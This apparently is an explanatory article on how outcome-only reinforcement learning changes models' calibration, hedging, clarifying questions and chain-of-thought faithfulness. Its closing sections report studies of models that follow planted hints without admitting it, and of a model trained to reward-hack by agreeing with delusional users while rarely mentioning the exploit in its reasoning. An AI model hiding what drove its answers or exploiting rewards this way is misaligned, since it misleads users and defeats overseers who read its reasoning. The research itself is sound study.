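Before reinforcement learning, the models' bets were almost exactly the correct probabilities. Afterwards, they moved towards whichever tool was the better choice. If only one try remains, the hammer works with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$, so the hammer is better when $\pi$ is above about 44%. After two failures in the first kind of game, a player who always switches wins 57% of the time, while one who switches 57% of the time, to match the correct belief, wins only 47%. Reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible player.

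An observer learns less from the choices of a better player. Someone who watched the original model choose many times could estimate the probability that the lock had changed. A perfect player picks the hammer every time, whether that probability is 57% after two failures or 87% after three, so its choices no longer distinguish the two cases. The trained models had moved only partway toward perfect play, but anyone who took their 77% rate of picking the hammer as the probability would already be misled. The experiment doesn't show whether the models still represented the original probability internally.

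Greater decisiveness also doesn't guarantee a better decision. In another set of runs, the researchers made early switching rare in the original games. When it made up at most 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned to switch. Reinforcement learning instead cut the small probability that the models gave to the hammer, the better choice, by between a quarter and a half. The models had often seen the key succeed but had hardly ever seen the hammer succeed. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned to switch.

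These models had at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 tokens, and they never described their uncertainty in words. Evidence from larger models is mixed. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that the probabilities for the first token of a response became more concentrated at each stage of Tülu 3's training, including RLVR. Kim and colleagues averaged over every token in the response and found that GRPO spread the probabilities out. A model could explore more in its reasoning while becoming more decisive about its answer, but neither study tested this.

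### Hedges in the answer

There is very little direct evidence that an outcome-only reward removes hedges from the answers users read. None of the experiments above counted hedges in final answers before and after such training. The reason to expect fewer hedges is the way the reward is calculated.

AbstentionBench, the closest thing to a direct test, found that Tülu 3 abstained less after its RLVR stage. But it counts both hedged answers and outright refusals as abstention, and the measure covers only questions that call for abstention. A model could stop refusing and still write "probably" just as often on ordinary questions.

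*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts hedges in answers before and after a different kind of training. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. Another language model's ratings determined which response was better. The share of answers with at least one hedge rose from 79% to 98% on one benchmark, from 77% to 100% on a second and from 11% to 55% on a third. When the wording of answers affects their score, training can evidently have a large effect on how often a model hedges.

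### Whether the wording matches the model's confidence

More hedging would help readers only if the hedges appeared where the model was unsure. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares how decisive each step of a model's reasoning sounds with how confident the model is internally. A language model scored the decisiveness of the wording from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated internal confidence in three ways: from the model's hidden states, from its token probabilities, and from how often it produced a consistent step when they resampled it. A step's faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between its decisiveness and confidence scores.

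Training two models to imitate R1's reasoning made them sound less sure without making them less confident. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence, judged from hidden states, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. Its overall faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Qwen2.5-7B changed in the same way. The models may have copied R1's "wait" and "maybe" without whatever led R1 to produce them. Because they learned by imitation, the comparison doesn't test reinforcement learning. The decisiveness score also covers the whole chain of thought, so it doesn't show whether the final answers became more cautious.

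A model's internal confidence is hard to measure. In the reasoning traces Gani and colleagues studied, decisive wording correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on token probabilities but at only 0.10 with confidence based on resampling. A model could therefore look fairly honest about its doubts by one measure and not by the other. Prompts that ask for faithful hedging had helped ordinary models but made almost no difference to reasoning models.

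### A reward for faithful uncertainty

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, put the match between stated and internal confidence into the reward. The model gives a confidence score for each sentence it writes. The training system estimates its internal confidence from the consistency of repeated responses, and calculates the share of sentences where the two are close, $F_{\text{gold}}$. The model also predicts this share, $F_{\text{pred}}$, and the accuracy of its prediction is

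$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

If a response is more faithful than average for its group, the system multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by $1+Z$. This is meant to favour responses that are faithful and whose faithfulness the model can judge. Separate parts of the reward cover correctness, calibration and format.

The researchers used 2,000 factual questions for training and ten datasets for testing. The summary score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means stated and internal confidence match perfectly.

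| Training, from Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness / accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: faithfulness / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 / 55% | 0.60 / 31% |
| Same rewards, without the multiplier | 0.51 / 59% | 0.77 / 40% |
| With the multiplier | 0.83 / 57% | 0.84 / 41% |

The middle row already includes a reward for faithfulness, so Qwen's small decline there isn't evidence about outcome-only training. The multiplier clearly helped, but it is less clear why. If the true share is 0.8 and the model predicts 0.3, the multiplier is still 1.75, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. Some of the gain could therefore come from giving faithfulness nearly twice as much weight in the better responses, whatever the model predicted.

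A separate model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, rewrites the answer with hedges that suit these numerical scores; the original model doesn't learn to do this. Faithfulness after rewriting was 0.83 for Qwen and 0.82 for Llama. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 when given a prompt designed to elicit faithful hedging, though newer models have since replaced both. Human judges preferred the rewritten hedges to those from an earlier fine-tuning method about 96% of the time when judging qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

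Because the rewriting is separate, a developer can change the style of the hedges without retraining the model. But the reward uses consistency to measure internal confidence, and in the traces that Gani and colleagues examined, consistency was the measure least related to wording. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time also counts as confident, so the reward treats stating that answer without a hedge as faithful.

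## Why models guess at missing information instead of asking

A mathematics contest has ten problems. Each correct answer adds points and each incorrect answer subtracts some. Olivia answers all ten and scores 29. How many did she get right? The answer depends on the point values, which are missing. If a correct answer gains 5 points and an incorrect one loses 2, she got seven right. If the values are 4 and 7, she got nine right. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this as an example of a missing-premise problem, which looks ordinary but lacks a fact needed for a unique answer.

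"I don't know" would be an honest reply, but "How many points is each answer worth?" would be more useful because the user can probably answer it. An outcome-only reward gives both replies 0. In ordinary RLVR, the episode ends after one response, so no user answers the question.

### When a question is worth asking

Let $p$ be the model's chance of success without the missing fact, $q$ its chance with the fact, and $c$ the cost of asking, in the same units as the reward for a correct answer. In a single-turn episode, a guess earns $p$ on average and a question earns 0, just as an abstention does. If a user replies and the model can then answer, a guess still earns $p$, but a question leads to an average of $q - c$. Asking therefore pays when

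$$q - p > c$$

Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time without a missing fact and 80% of the time with it. If the user can reply and there is a 0.1 penalty for asking, the expected reward is 0.7 for asking and 0.3 for guessing. If the episode ends after a single turn, asking earns 0 and guessing still earns 0.3 on average. In a GRPO group where half the responses ask and half guess, the expected advantage of asking is therefore +0.2 in the interactive case and −0.15 in the single-turn case.

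By the same condition, the model should not ask when the problem is complete, because $q$ then equals $p$ and a question only adds a penalty. If the user gives a useful reply with probability $u$, and the model can guess otherwise, the gain from asking shrinks to $u(q-p)$. With the numbers above, asking is still better than guessing as long as more than 20% of replies are useful.

Sometimes the model needs two facts, and the first is no help without the second. If success stays at 30% after one reply and rises to 80% after two, a model that asks once and then guesses gets 0.2, less than if it had guessed at the start. A model that asks twice gets 0.6. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the general rule as a value of information. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ a possible question, $o$ the user's reply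 and $U(y)$ the user's benefit from a result $y$, the value of asking is

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\Bigl[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h,a,o]\Bigr] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h]$$

The value of asking a question is the best result the model can expect after hearing the reply, averaged over the replies the user might give, minus the best result it can expect if it answers now.

### The 2025 missing-premise study

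Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, gave released models four sets of defective problems. They wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables, attached the wrong questions to 300 elementary word problems, and deleted a necessary condition from 582 school problems and 58 competition problems. One of the simplest questions was "What is the value of $a$?" with no other information about $a$. R1 spent several minutes and thousands of tokens on it and then answered 2.

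The table gives the results for the 582 school problems and the complete originals. In the last column, a response counts as abstaining if it identified the gap and then declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

| Model, from Fan and colleagues | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, missing premise | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
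| R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |

Most of the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a premise was missing, and abstained less than the ordinary models did. They often noted early that a premise might be missing, but then went back over the question and tried to guess what the user had meant. The ordinary models still missed the gap about half the time here, and abstained on only 6% to 38% of the competition problems.

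The study provides little evidence about the effect of the reward, because it compares finished models that differ in many ways. s1.1, which learned by imitating worked examples, abstained as rarely as R1 did. o1, whose developers used a great deal of reinforcement learning, has the best score in the table. Fan and colleagues also found that models learned the long, fruitless reasoning through distillation, which trains them on other models' outputs.

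Tong and colleagues isolated the effect of this training. They trained two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO on complete problems only, rewarding correct answers. They scored the models on 274 missing-premise problems that three human experts had checked. A response gets 0 if it silently invents the missing fact, 25 if it states its assumption, 50 if it abstains, 75 if it gives a formula in terms of the unknown, and 100 if it asks for the fact. After training, the average score fell from 22.8 to 8.7 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 29.2 to 5.3 for the 14-billion-parameter one.

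For Llama, though, it rose from 3.3 to 6.2. Unlike Llama, the Qwen models had supervised training on the team's synthetic data before PPO, so PPO may have removed habits they had only just learned. The 8-billion-parameter model lost its tendency to object without being prompted, but it kept some ability to abstain when told that it could. When instructed to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, it did so correctly on 74% of one set of unanswerable problems, compared with 73% before PPO.

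### A reward for asking, conditioning or abstaining

Tong and colleagues propose a training method called ACA-RL, after the three acceptable responses to a missing premise: ask, condition or abstain. To condition is to answer with a formula. If a correct answer in Olivia's contest gains $a$ points and a wrong one loses $b$, she got

$$\frac{29 + 10b}{a+b}$$

problems right, which covers every possible scoring rule.

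To make training data, the researchers had a language model break a complete problem into its conditions and graph how the solution depends on them. The model then removed information from one condition the solution needs, for example by deleting a number or replacing "between Shalini and Neetu" with "sitting with Shalini and Neetu", and rewrote the problem to read naturally. An automatic check discarded problems that were still solvable, and it agreed with human experts on 93% of a sample of 556. This produced 120,000 problems, each with a note of what was missing.

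During training, about 30% of the problems lacked a premise. On those, a judge model sorted each response into one of five categories, with these rewards:

| Response to a missing premise | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | 1.0 |
| Answers with a formula | 0.6 |
| Abstains | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 |
| Silently invents the fact | −1.0 |

The main comparison is with a model trained on the same synthetic problems and rewarded only for answering "I don't know". Both Qwen3-8B columns below come from the same runs.

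| Training, from Tong and colleagues | Missing-premise score: Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K accuracy: Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete problems only | 8.7 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 93.9% |
| Reward for "I don't know" | 48.7 | 49.4 | 51.3 | 88.0% |
| ACA-RL | 51.7 | 57.2 | 53.6 | 91.5% |

A model that abstained every time would score 50, so abstaining alone would have achieved nearly all of the improvement. The average score doesn't show the mix of responses, and Tong and colleagues saw formulas and questions gradually replace some of the early abstentions during training. But asking never became the main response, although it earns the highest reward. A likely reason is that the models seldom asked to begin with, and training can only reinforce responses that a model produces. The benchmark also uses the same categories as the reward, which favours ACA-RL.

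The loss of accuracy depends on what share of the problems lack a premise. In a shorter trial on 10,000 problems, accuracy on GSM8K was 92% when a tenth of the problems lacked a premise and 82% when half did. The missing-premise score was 28 in the first case and 53 in the second.

ACA-RL still works in a single turn. The model gets its point as soon as it asks, and no user replies, so nothing tests whether the question would have helped. Because the reward is for asking itself, it doesn't depend on whether $q - p > c$. Only the complete problems in the mixture, where a question gets no reward, discourage the model from asking every time.

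### A user who replies

*Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIL, a training method that gives the model up to four turns in each training episode. If a problem lacks a premise and the model answers "insufficient information", the training environment supplies the missing sentence and the model tries again. If the model attempts a solution instead, it gets negative feedback and no reward for that turn.

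They made the incomplete problems by deleting one sentence with a number in it from school mathematics problems, and mixed them equally with complete ones. For an incomplete problem, the reward is

$$0.3 \times r_{\text{base}} \times 0.5^{\,n} + 0.7 \times r_{\text{correct}}$$

where $n$ is the number of turns the model used before it reported the gap, and the second term applies only if the final answer is right. On a complete problem, a correct answer earns $r_{\text{correct}}$ and a needless report costs 2.

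If $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{correct}}$ are both 1, a model that reports the gap immediately and then solves the problem earns 1. A model that first tries an answer, gets negative feedback and only then reports the gap earns 0.85. The difference of 0.15 is small compared with the penalty of 2 for a false alarm. If the model is equally likely to solve the problem either way, reporting the gap immediately is better only when it is at least 93% sure that something is missing. The reward trains a fairly cautious form of early detection, which is possible because a model that guesses gets negative feedback from the environment.

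The next table shows the share of incomplete GSM8K problems that each model eventually solved. "Prompt" means the untrained model given a note that problems may lack information, and "supervised" means the model trained on examples from the same data.

| Model, from Qiu and colleagues | Untrained | Prompt | Supervised | GRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.8% | 21.0% | 31.6% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.6% | 54.9% | 62.7% | 73.5% |
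| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.0% | 44.6% | 48.4% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.3% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 72.8% |

GRIL did best for every model, but a sentence in the prompt produced most of the gain for three of the four. The smallest Qwen2.5 model benefited most from training. It reported 91% of the gaps, up from 5%, and its responses shrank from 810 tokens to 479. On a mixture of complete and incomplete problems, 96% of its reports were justified, about the same as before training.

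Accuracy on complete problems also rose, from 52% to 70% on GSM8K for that model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deciding whether a problem is solvable makes models reason more carefully. But the models had also just trained on thousands of similar problems, and this simpler explanation is hard to rule out without a comparison to ordinary RLVR on the same problems.

GRIL teaches a model to stop more than it teaches it to ask. When the model signals "insufficient information", the environment always supplies the right missing sentence, whereas a real user would need to be told what was missing.

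### What makes one question better than another

Other methods try to reward questions for their content. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a model for tasks such as booking restaurants and trains. One part of the reward was for putting the right tags around reasoning and questions, and the other was for questions that a judge model rated as relevant, specific and helpful. The model got no reward for completing the booking, but its success rate on MultiWOZ, a standard set of such tasks, still rose from 25.6% to 46.2%. This works as long as the judge gives high ratings to the questions that users need, but the reward doesn't measure whether it does.

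Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measure a question by what its reply does to the correct answer. A frozen copy of the model calculates how likely the stored answer $y^*$ is with the user's reply $u_t$ in the conversation and with the reply removed:

$$\log P(y^* \mid \text{with } u_t) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{without } u_t)$$

If the reply raises the answer's likelihood from 0.2 to 0.6, the log-likelihood rises by about 1.1, and the model's reward is 0.3 times that. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table covering two years. An untrained model asked for more context, and when the user repeated the request, it gave a wrong figure that combined both years. The trained model asked which period the user meant.

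This term can't help in a conversation where the model never asks, so there is a second term. It adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous query, and subtracts 0.3 when the model fails to ask about an ambiguous query or asks about a clear one. Removing each term in turn shows what it contributes. The answer score here measures word overlap between the model's answer and the stored answer.

| Reward, from Li and colleagues | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
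|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer and value of the reply | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Before reinforcement learning, this model never asked clarifying questions. After training with a simulated user who replied and a reward only for the answer, it asked about one in eleven of the ambiguous queries. An outcome reward can therefore produce some asking when someone replies, but in this run the model still missed most of the benefit of asking. The ambiguity bonus had the largest effect on how often the model asked, but it required a label for every training query.

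Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) scored questions about bug reports directly, after rejecting the idea of rewarding them by whether a coding agent then fixed the bug. That would have required a full run of the agent, with up to 30 steps, for each set of questions, and a failed run wouldn't have shown which question was at fault. Their scoring favored questions that asked for something the report didn't already contain, avoided stock phrasing, could be answered by the person who filed the report, and concerned a type of information that tends to matter. They gave error messages the highest weight because their presence had best predicted a successful fix in 700 earlier runs, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

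CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model, asks its questions before a separate agent starts work. The agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs from shortened reports alone, 36.8% when it also had answers to CLARITI's questions, and 41.6% from the full reports. With answers to GPT-5's questions it fixed 35.6%, but GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per bug, compared with 3.0 for CLARITI. When the researchers left answerability out of CLARITI's reward, the agent's success rate dropped to 24.4%. Unanswerable questions apparently do some harm beyond wasting the user's time, perhaps by cluttering the agent's instructions.

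### Reward for the final result alone

M R and colleagues tested how well a model does when it gets no reward for the questions themselves. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details, and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. Qwen3-8B could question a simulated user who knew the full description, and then had to write a description of its own. Its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its description.

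When the model had to ask exactly one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. A version trained with a user who might lose patience recovered 76.4%. When the models couldn't ask questions, they all recovered between 14% and 18%, so training made almost no difference. Training with this reward had improved the models' questions, even though no judge rated them.

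The trained models did worse when they could choose how many questions to ask, up to twice the number of hidden details. With a patient user, they asked between two and five fewer questions on average than in the fixed condition. Across all settings, having the choice lowered recovery by 7 to 13 points. Once M R and colleagues adjusted for the number of questions, the difference in recovery was no longer significant, so the models seem to have missed details because they stopped asking early.

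It isn't clear that the reward itself is to blame. The number of questions was fixed in training, so the model never practised deciding when to stop asking, and the reward could hardly have taught it to. Questions also carried no penalty, so the model would have had no incentive to stop early.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, trained a model to choose between asking and answering. The model plays a shopping assistant that has to work out which item a customer means. It gets a reward of 1 for the right item and −1 for a wrong one, loses 0.1 for each question, and can ask up to three. If there are four candidates and each reply rules out half of those left, the average reward is −0.5 for guessing immediately, −0.1 for guessing after one question, and 0.8 for answering after two, so most of the gain comes from the second question.

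In one of five GRPO runs, the model learned to guess instead of asking a second question. It had started out asking sensible questions because it had been trained to imitate a program that knew the right item. After about 8,000 training conversations, it stopped asking second questions, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84% of the conversations that needed two or more. The other four runs didn't collapse like this, but on average GRPO still did worse on those conversations than the imitation model it started from. When two questions were needed, the GRPO models asked exactly two and chose the right item 66% of the time, compared with 86% for the imitation model.

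Only about 9% of the training conversations needed more than one question, so GRPO had few chances to reinforce asking a second one. GRPO also gives every token in a conversation the same advantage, so a useful question and a redundant one got equal credit.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method, BACE, gets a better result than GRPO with the same reward. It freezes the imitation model, which writes one possible question and one possible answer, and trains a small component to choose between them. Before the main training, the researchers taught this component the value of each choice by playing out both from the same points in the conversation. In all five runs, BACE learned to keep asking while more than one candidate remained, and it matched the imitation model's overall reward. BACE also had an explicit list of the remaining candidates, which the model trained with GRPO had to infer. The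 comparison still shows that a reward for the final result, minus a small penalty per question, can support the right amount of asking, but it doesn't show why GRPO fell short. ArCHer, another method the researchers tried, estimates the value of each turn separately, yet it also did worse than the imitation model on conversations that needed several questions.

### Needless questions

Models can also fail in the opposite way, by asking too much. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from long tasks for AI agents, such as fixing code or combining results from several tools, and let the agents ask a simulated user questions. They also kept some variants in which agents could reliably infer what was missing without asking.

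On a set of tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions per run, yet access to the user raised both models' success rates by the same 32 points. A judge model found over-asking in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions, compared with 8% to 12% for two Gemini 3 models, which more often asked too little. Asking often helped GPT-5.2 on the coding tasks, where it asked in 81% of runs and gained 22 points, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The rewards used to train them aren't public, so the results can't show what caused the habits.

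Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about how busy the user was. In 300 runs with a busy executive, it asked 124 questions, and its average score for partial progress was 16.7 points higher than in runs without a user, a gain of about 0.4 of a full score per question. With no description of the user, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. With a supervisor who was waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The 80 questions it asked beyond the 186 therefore added 2.3 points to the average, or about 0.09 of a full score each, though a difference this small could be noise. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, those 80 would not have been worth asking.

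Needless questions can outnumber useful ones even when a model questions only a modest share of clear queries. The model trained by Li and colleagues asked for clarification on about 87% of ambiguous queries and 26% of clear ones. Only 16% of the queries in that dataset are ambiguous, so at these rates around three in five of its questions were about queries that were already clear.

### Simulated users and real ones

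Nearly all these results depend on a simulated user who has the missing fact and gives it when asked. Qiu and colleagues also tested less helpful simulated users. When replies mixed the fact with irrelevant chatter, the smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded 47% of the time after GRIL, compared with 13% before training and 62% in the main test. When the user said only "I don't know", the trained model usually stopped instead of inventing a number.

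People who report bugs may also not know the answer. Even after training, only 37% of CLARITI's questions asked for information that was in the full report but missing from the shortened one. If replies are useful 37% of the time, the expected gain from a question in the earlier calculation is 0.185, still more than the 0.1 penalty for asking. If a useful reply raised the chance of success by 20 points instead of 50, the expected gain would be only 0.074, and the question would no longer be worth asking.

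M R and colleagues went furthest in checking their simulation against people. In each of 456 rounds, one of 76 participants looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image, and answered as many questions as they liked. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the final images moved closer to the photograph by an average of 0.016 with the trained model and 0.0085 with the untrained one. The trained model's advantage was smaller than in the simulation, but the two results are hard to compare because the participants' requests, typically about 74 words long, left out an unknown number of details.

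With the trained model, participants answered an average of 2.8 questions and finished in 440 seconds, compared with 4.9 questions and 534 seconds with the untrained one. They still read and wrote more in total with the trained model, because its questions were about 21 words longer and drew longer replies. In the simulation, the trained model had asked more questions than the untrained one when it could choose. The simulated user's patience ran out at random, regardless of the questions, but M R and colleagues suspect that real people stop once they feel they have said enough.

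## Whether the written reasoning still produces the answer

When a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, outcome-only training gives the same reward for answering 77 whether the model added the primes or already knew the total. The difference matters to a reader who checks the addition before trusting the answer, and to a developer who reads chains of thought to catch misbehaviour.

Reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they change the reasoning or the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

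### Cutting the reasoning and planting hints

One kind of test cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer immediately. If the model still gives 77 after writing only "To find the sum of the primes", the rest of the reasoning had no effect on the answer. Other versions delete a single step or replace part of the reasoning with filler.

Such tests can underestimate how much a model uses its reasoning. A model may solve the problem early and spend the rest of the chain checking, so removing the second half doesn't change the answer. If the chain contains two complete derivations, the model can still reach the answer after losing either one. The tests can also overestimate how much the model uses its reasoning, because stopping it partway through puts it in an unfamiliar situation, which alone may change its answer. Even when the answer depends on the reasoning, the steps may be logically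 invalid, or the chain may leave out something else that influenced the answer.

In the other kind of test, the researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. This test catches omissions that truncation misses, but it covers only the influence that the researcher planted. Some switches also happen by chance, in which case the model had nothing to disclose. Copying a hint takes no reasoning, so a model that does it without comment may still write faithful reasoning on problems that it has to work through.

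Many recent studies measure monitorability, which is how well a person or another model can detect what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. A chain of thought can help a monitor even if it doesn't fully explain how the model reached its answer.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues built two measures for their before-and-after tests of RLVR. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is a graded version of the truncation test. Suppose a model reads a question $q$, writes the reasoning tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ and gives the answer $y$. Let $p_k$ be the probability of $y$ when the model has to answer after only the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ the probability after all of them. Then

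$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\bigl(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\bigr)$$

Each Bernoulli distribution splits the probability between $y$ and every other answer. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if they don't overlap. A model scores about 1 if it gives 77 no chance until the very end of its reasoning and then becomes certain of it, about 0.5 if it becomes certain halfway through, and 0 if it was certain from the start.

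Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) tests whether someone else could get the answer from the chain. The researchers delete any statement of the answer from the reasoning, leaving $t'$, and ask GPT-4o-mini to follow it twice, once with the question and once without:

$$\text{SR} = \mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat{y}(t') = \hat{y}(q,t')\bigr]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is GPT-4o-mini's answer, and SR is 1 if its answers with and without the question match and 0 if they don't. A chain that writes out the eight primes passes because GPT-4o-mini can add them without seeing the question. If the chain only describes a plan for adding them, it fails, because GPT-4o-mini needs the question to get the numbers. The test is lenient, since a chain can pass with steps missing. A second verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, gave almost the same scores.

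In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of generated puzzles and exercises that a program can score. The tasks included geometry, Caesar ciphers and the Tower of Hanoi. Before this training, the model could already solve each task some of the time. Each run used 20,000 examples and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

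Causal importance fell in 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell in 17. In the rest, they held steady or rose. In 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model had settled on its answer before it started to reason. A model that solved the problem in the first tenth of its reasoning and then checked its work would also score low, but low scores tended to go with short, vague reasoning. On a task about manipulating matrices, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a restatement of the required operations. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

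To test whether the model needed its reasoning, Yu and colleagues repeated the training with a prompt that made it answer directly. On tasks where both measures were below 0.15 at the end of training, the model trained to reason was on average 5 percentage points less accurate than the one that answered directly. On tasks where either measure was high, it was 18 points more accurate. This is the study's best evidence that much of the low-scoring reasoning didn't help produce the answer, because it compares accuracy and doesn't rely on cutting a chain short.

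Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where RLVR raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell in 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. But both measures also rose on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, where accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. Causal importance went from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. A small model can hardly solve such problems without working through them, so correct answers mostly come from chains of reasoning that help, and the reward reinforces those chains.

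The model tended to keep writing useful reasoning on tasks where it already did so before RLVR. The rank correlations between initial and final scores were 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. Yu and colleagues then changed how the model reasoned before RLVR on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. They had o3-mini write worked solutions, trained the model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answer, and ran RLVR as before.

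| Worked solutions before RLVR, from Yu and colleagues | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy ended at about 30% without the worked solutions and between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. After this preparation, both measures rose during RLVR, although the same reward had lowered them before. An outcome-only reward can evidently strengthen useful reasoning when a model already writes some useful reasoning.

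### Whether models admit to using hints

The hint studies of 2025 shaped the debate, though developers have since replaced the models they tested. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a model switched to the suggested answer. A judge model decided whether the chain of thought acknowledged the cue's influence, and merely repeating the cue did not count. When the cue was a professor's opinion, R1 acknowledged its influence in 59% of these cases and V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, in 7%.

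| Cue, from Chua and Evans | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

When the user simply asked "Are you sure?", hardly any model of either kind admitted that this had changed its answer.

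Chua and Evans suggest that reasoning models may disclose more because of outcome-only reward. Developers usually train chat models with learned reward models that score the whole response, which may score a confident explanation higher than an admission that a professor's opinion swayed the answer. To test this, Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a reward model, and it gave higher scores to the responses that hid the cue. A correctness check neither rewards nor punishes the admission. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. R1's training was also not purely outcome-only.

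*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, reached a less favourable conclusion. According to Basu and Chakraborty's summary in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), it found disclosure in only 1% to 20% of cases. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues cite it in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) as evidence that a model can exploit a flaw in its reward without mentioning this in its chain of thought. The two hint studies are compatible, because reasoning models may disclose more than chat models and still disclose little. In the table above, R1 disclosed the cue's influence less than half the time for every cue except the professor's opinion.

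In a more recent experiment with a similar hint test, Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a hint to a wrong answer. They rewarded the hinted answer when there was a hint and the correct answer otherwise. In a second task, the model received more reward for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user seemed to trust AI uncritically. Models that had learned these exploits mentioned them inconsistently, and usually in passing. In the second task, the model rarely explained in its chain of thought why it contradicted some users and agreed with others.

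Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without any written reasoning, so whether the chain of thought mentions them is a matter of habit. The results don't show that a model would mention an exploit just as rarely if it took several steps to work out.

### Monitorability during RLVR

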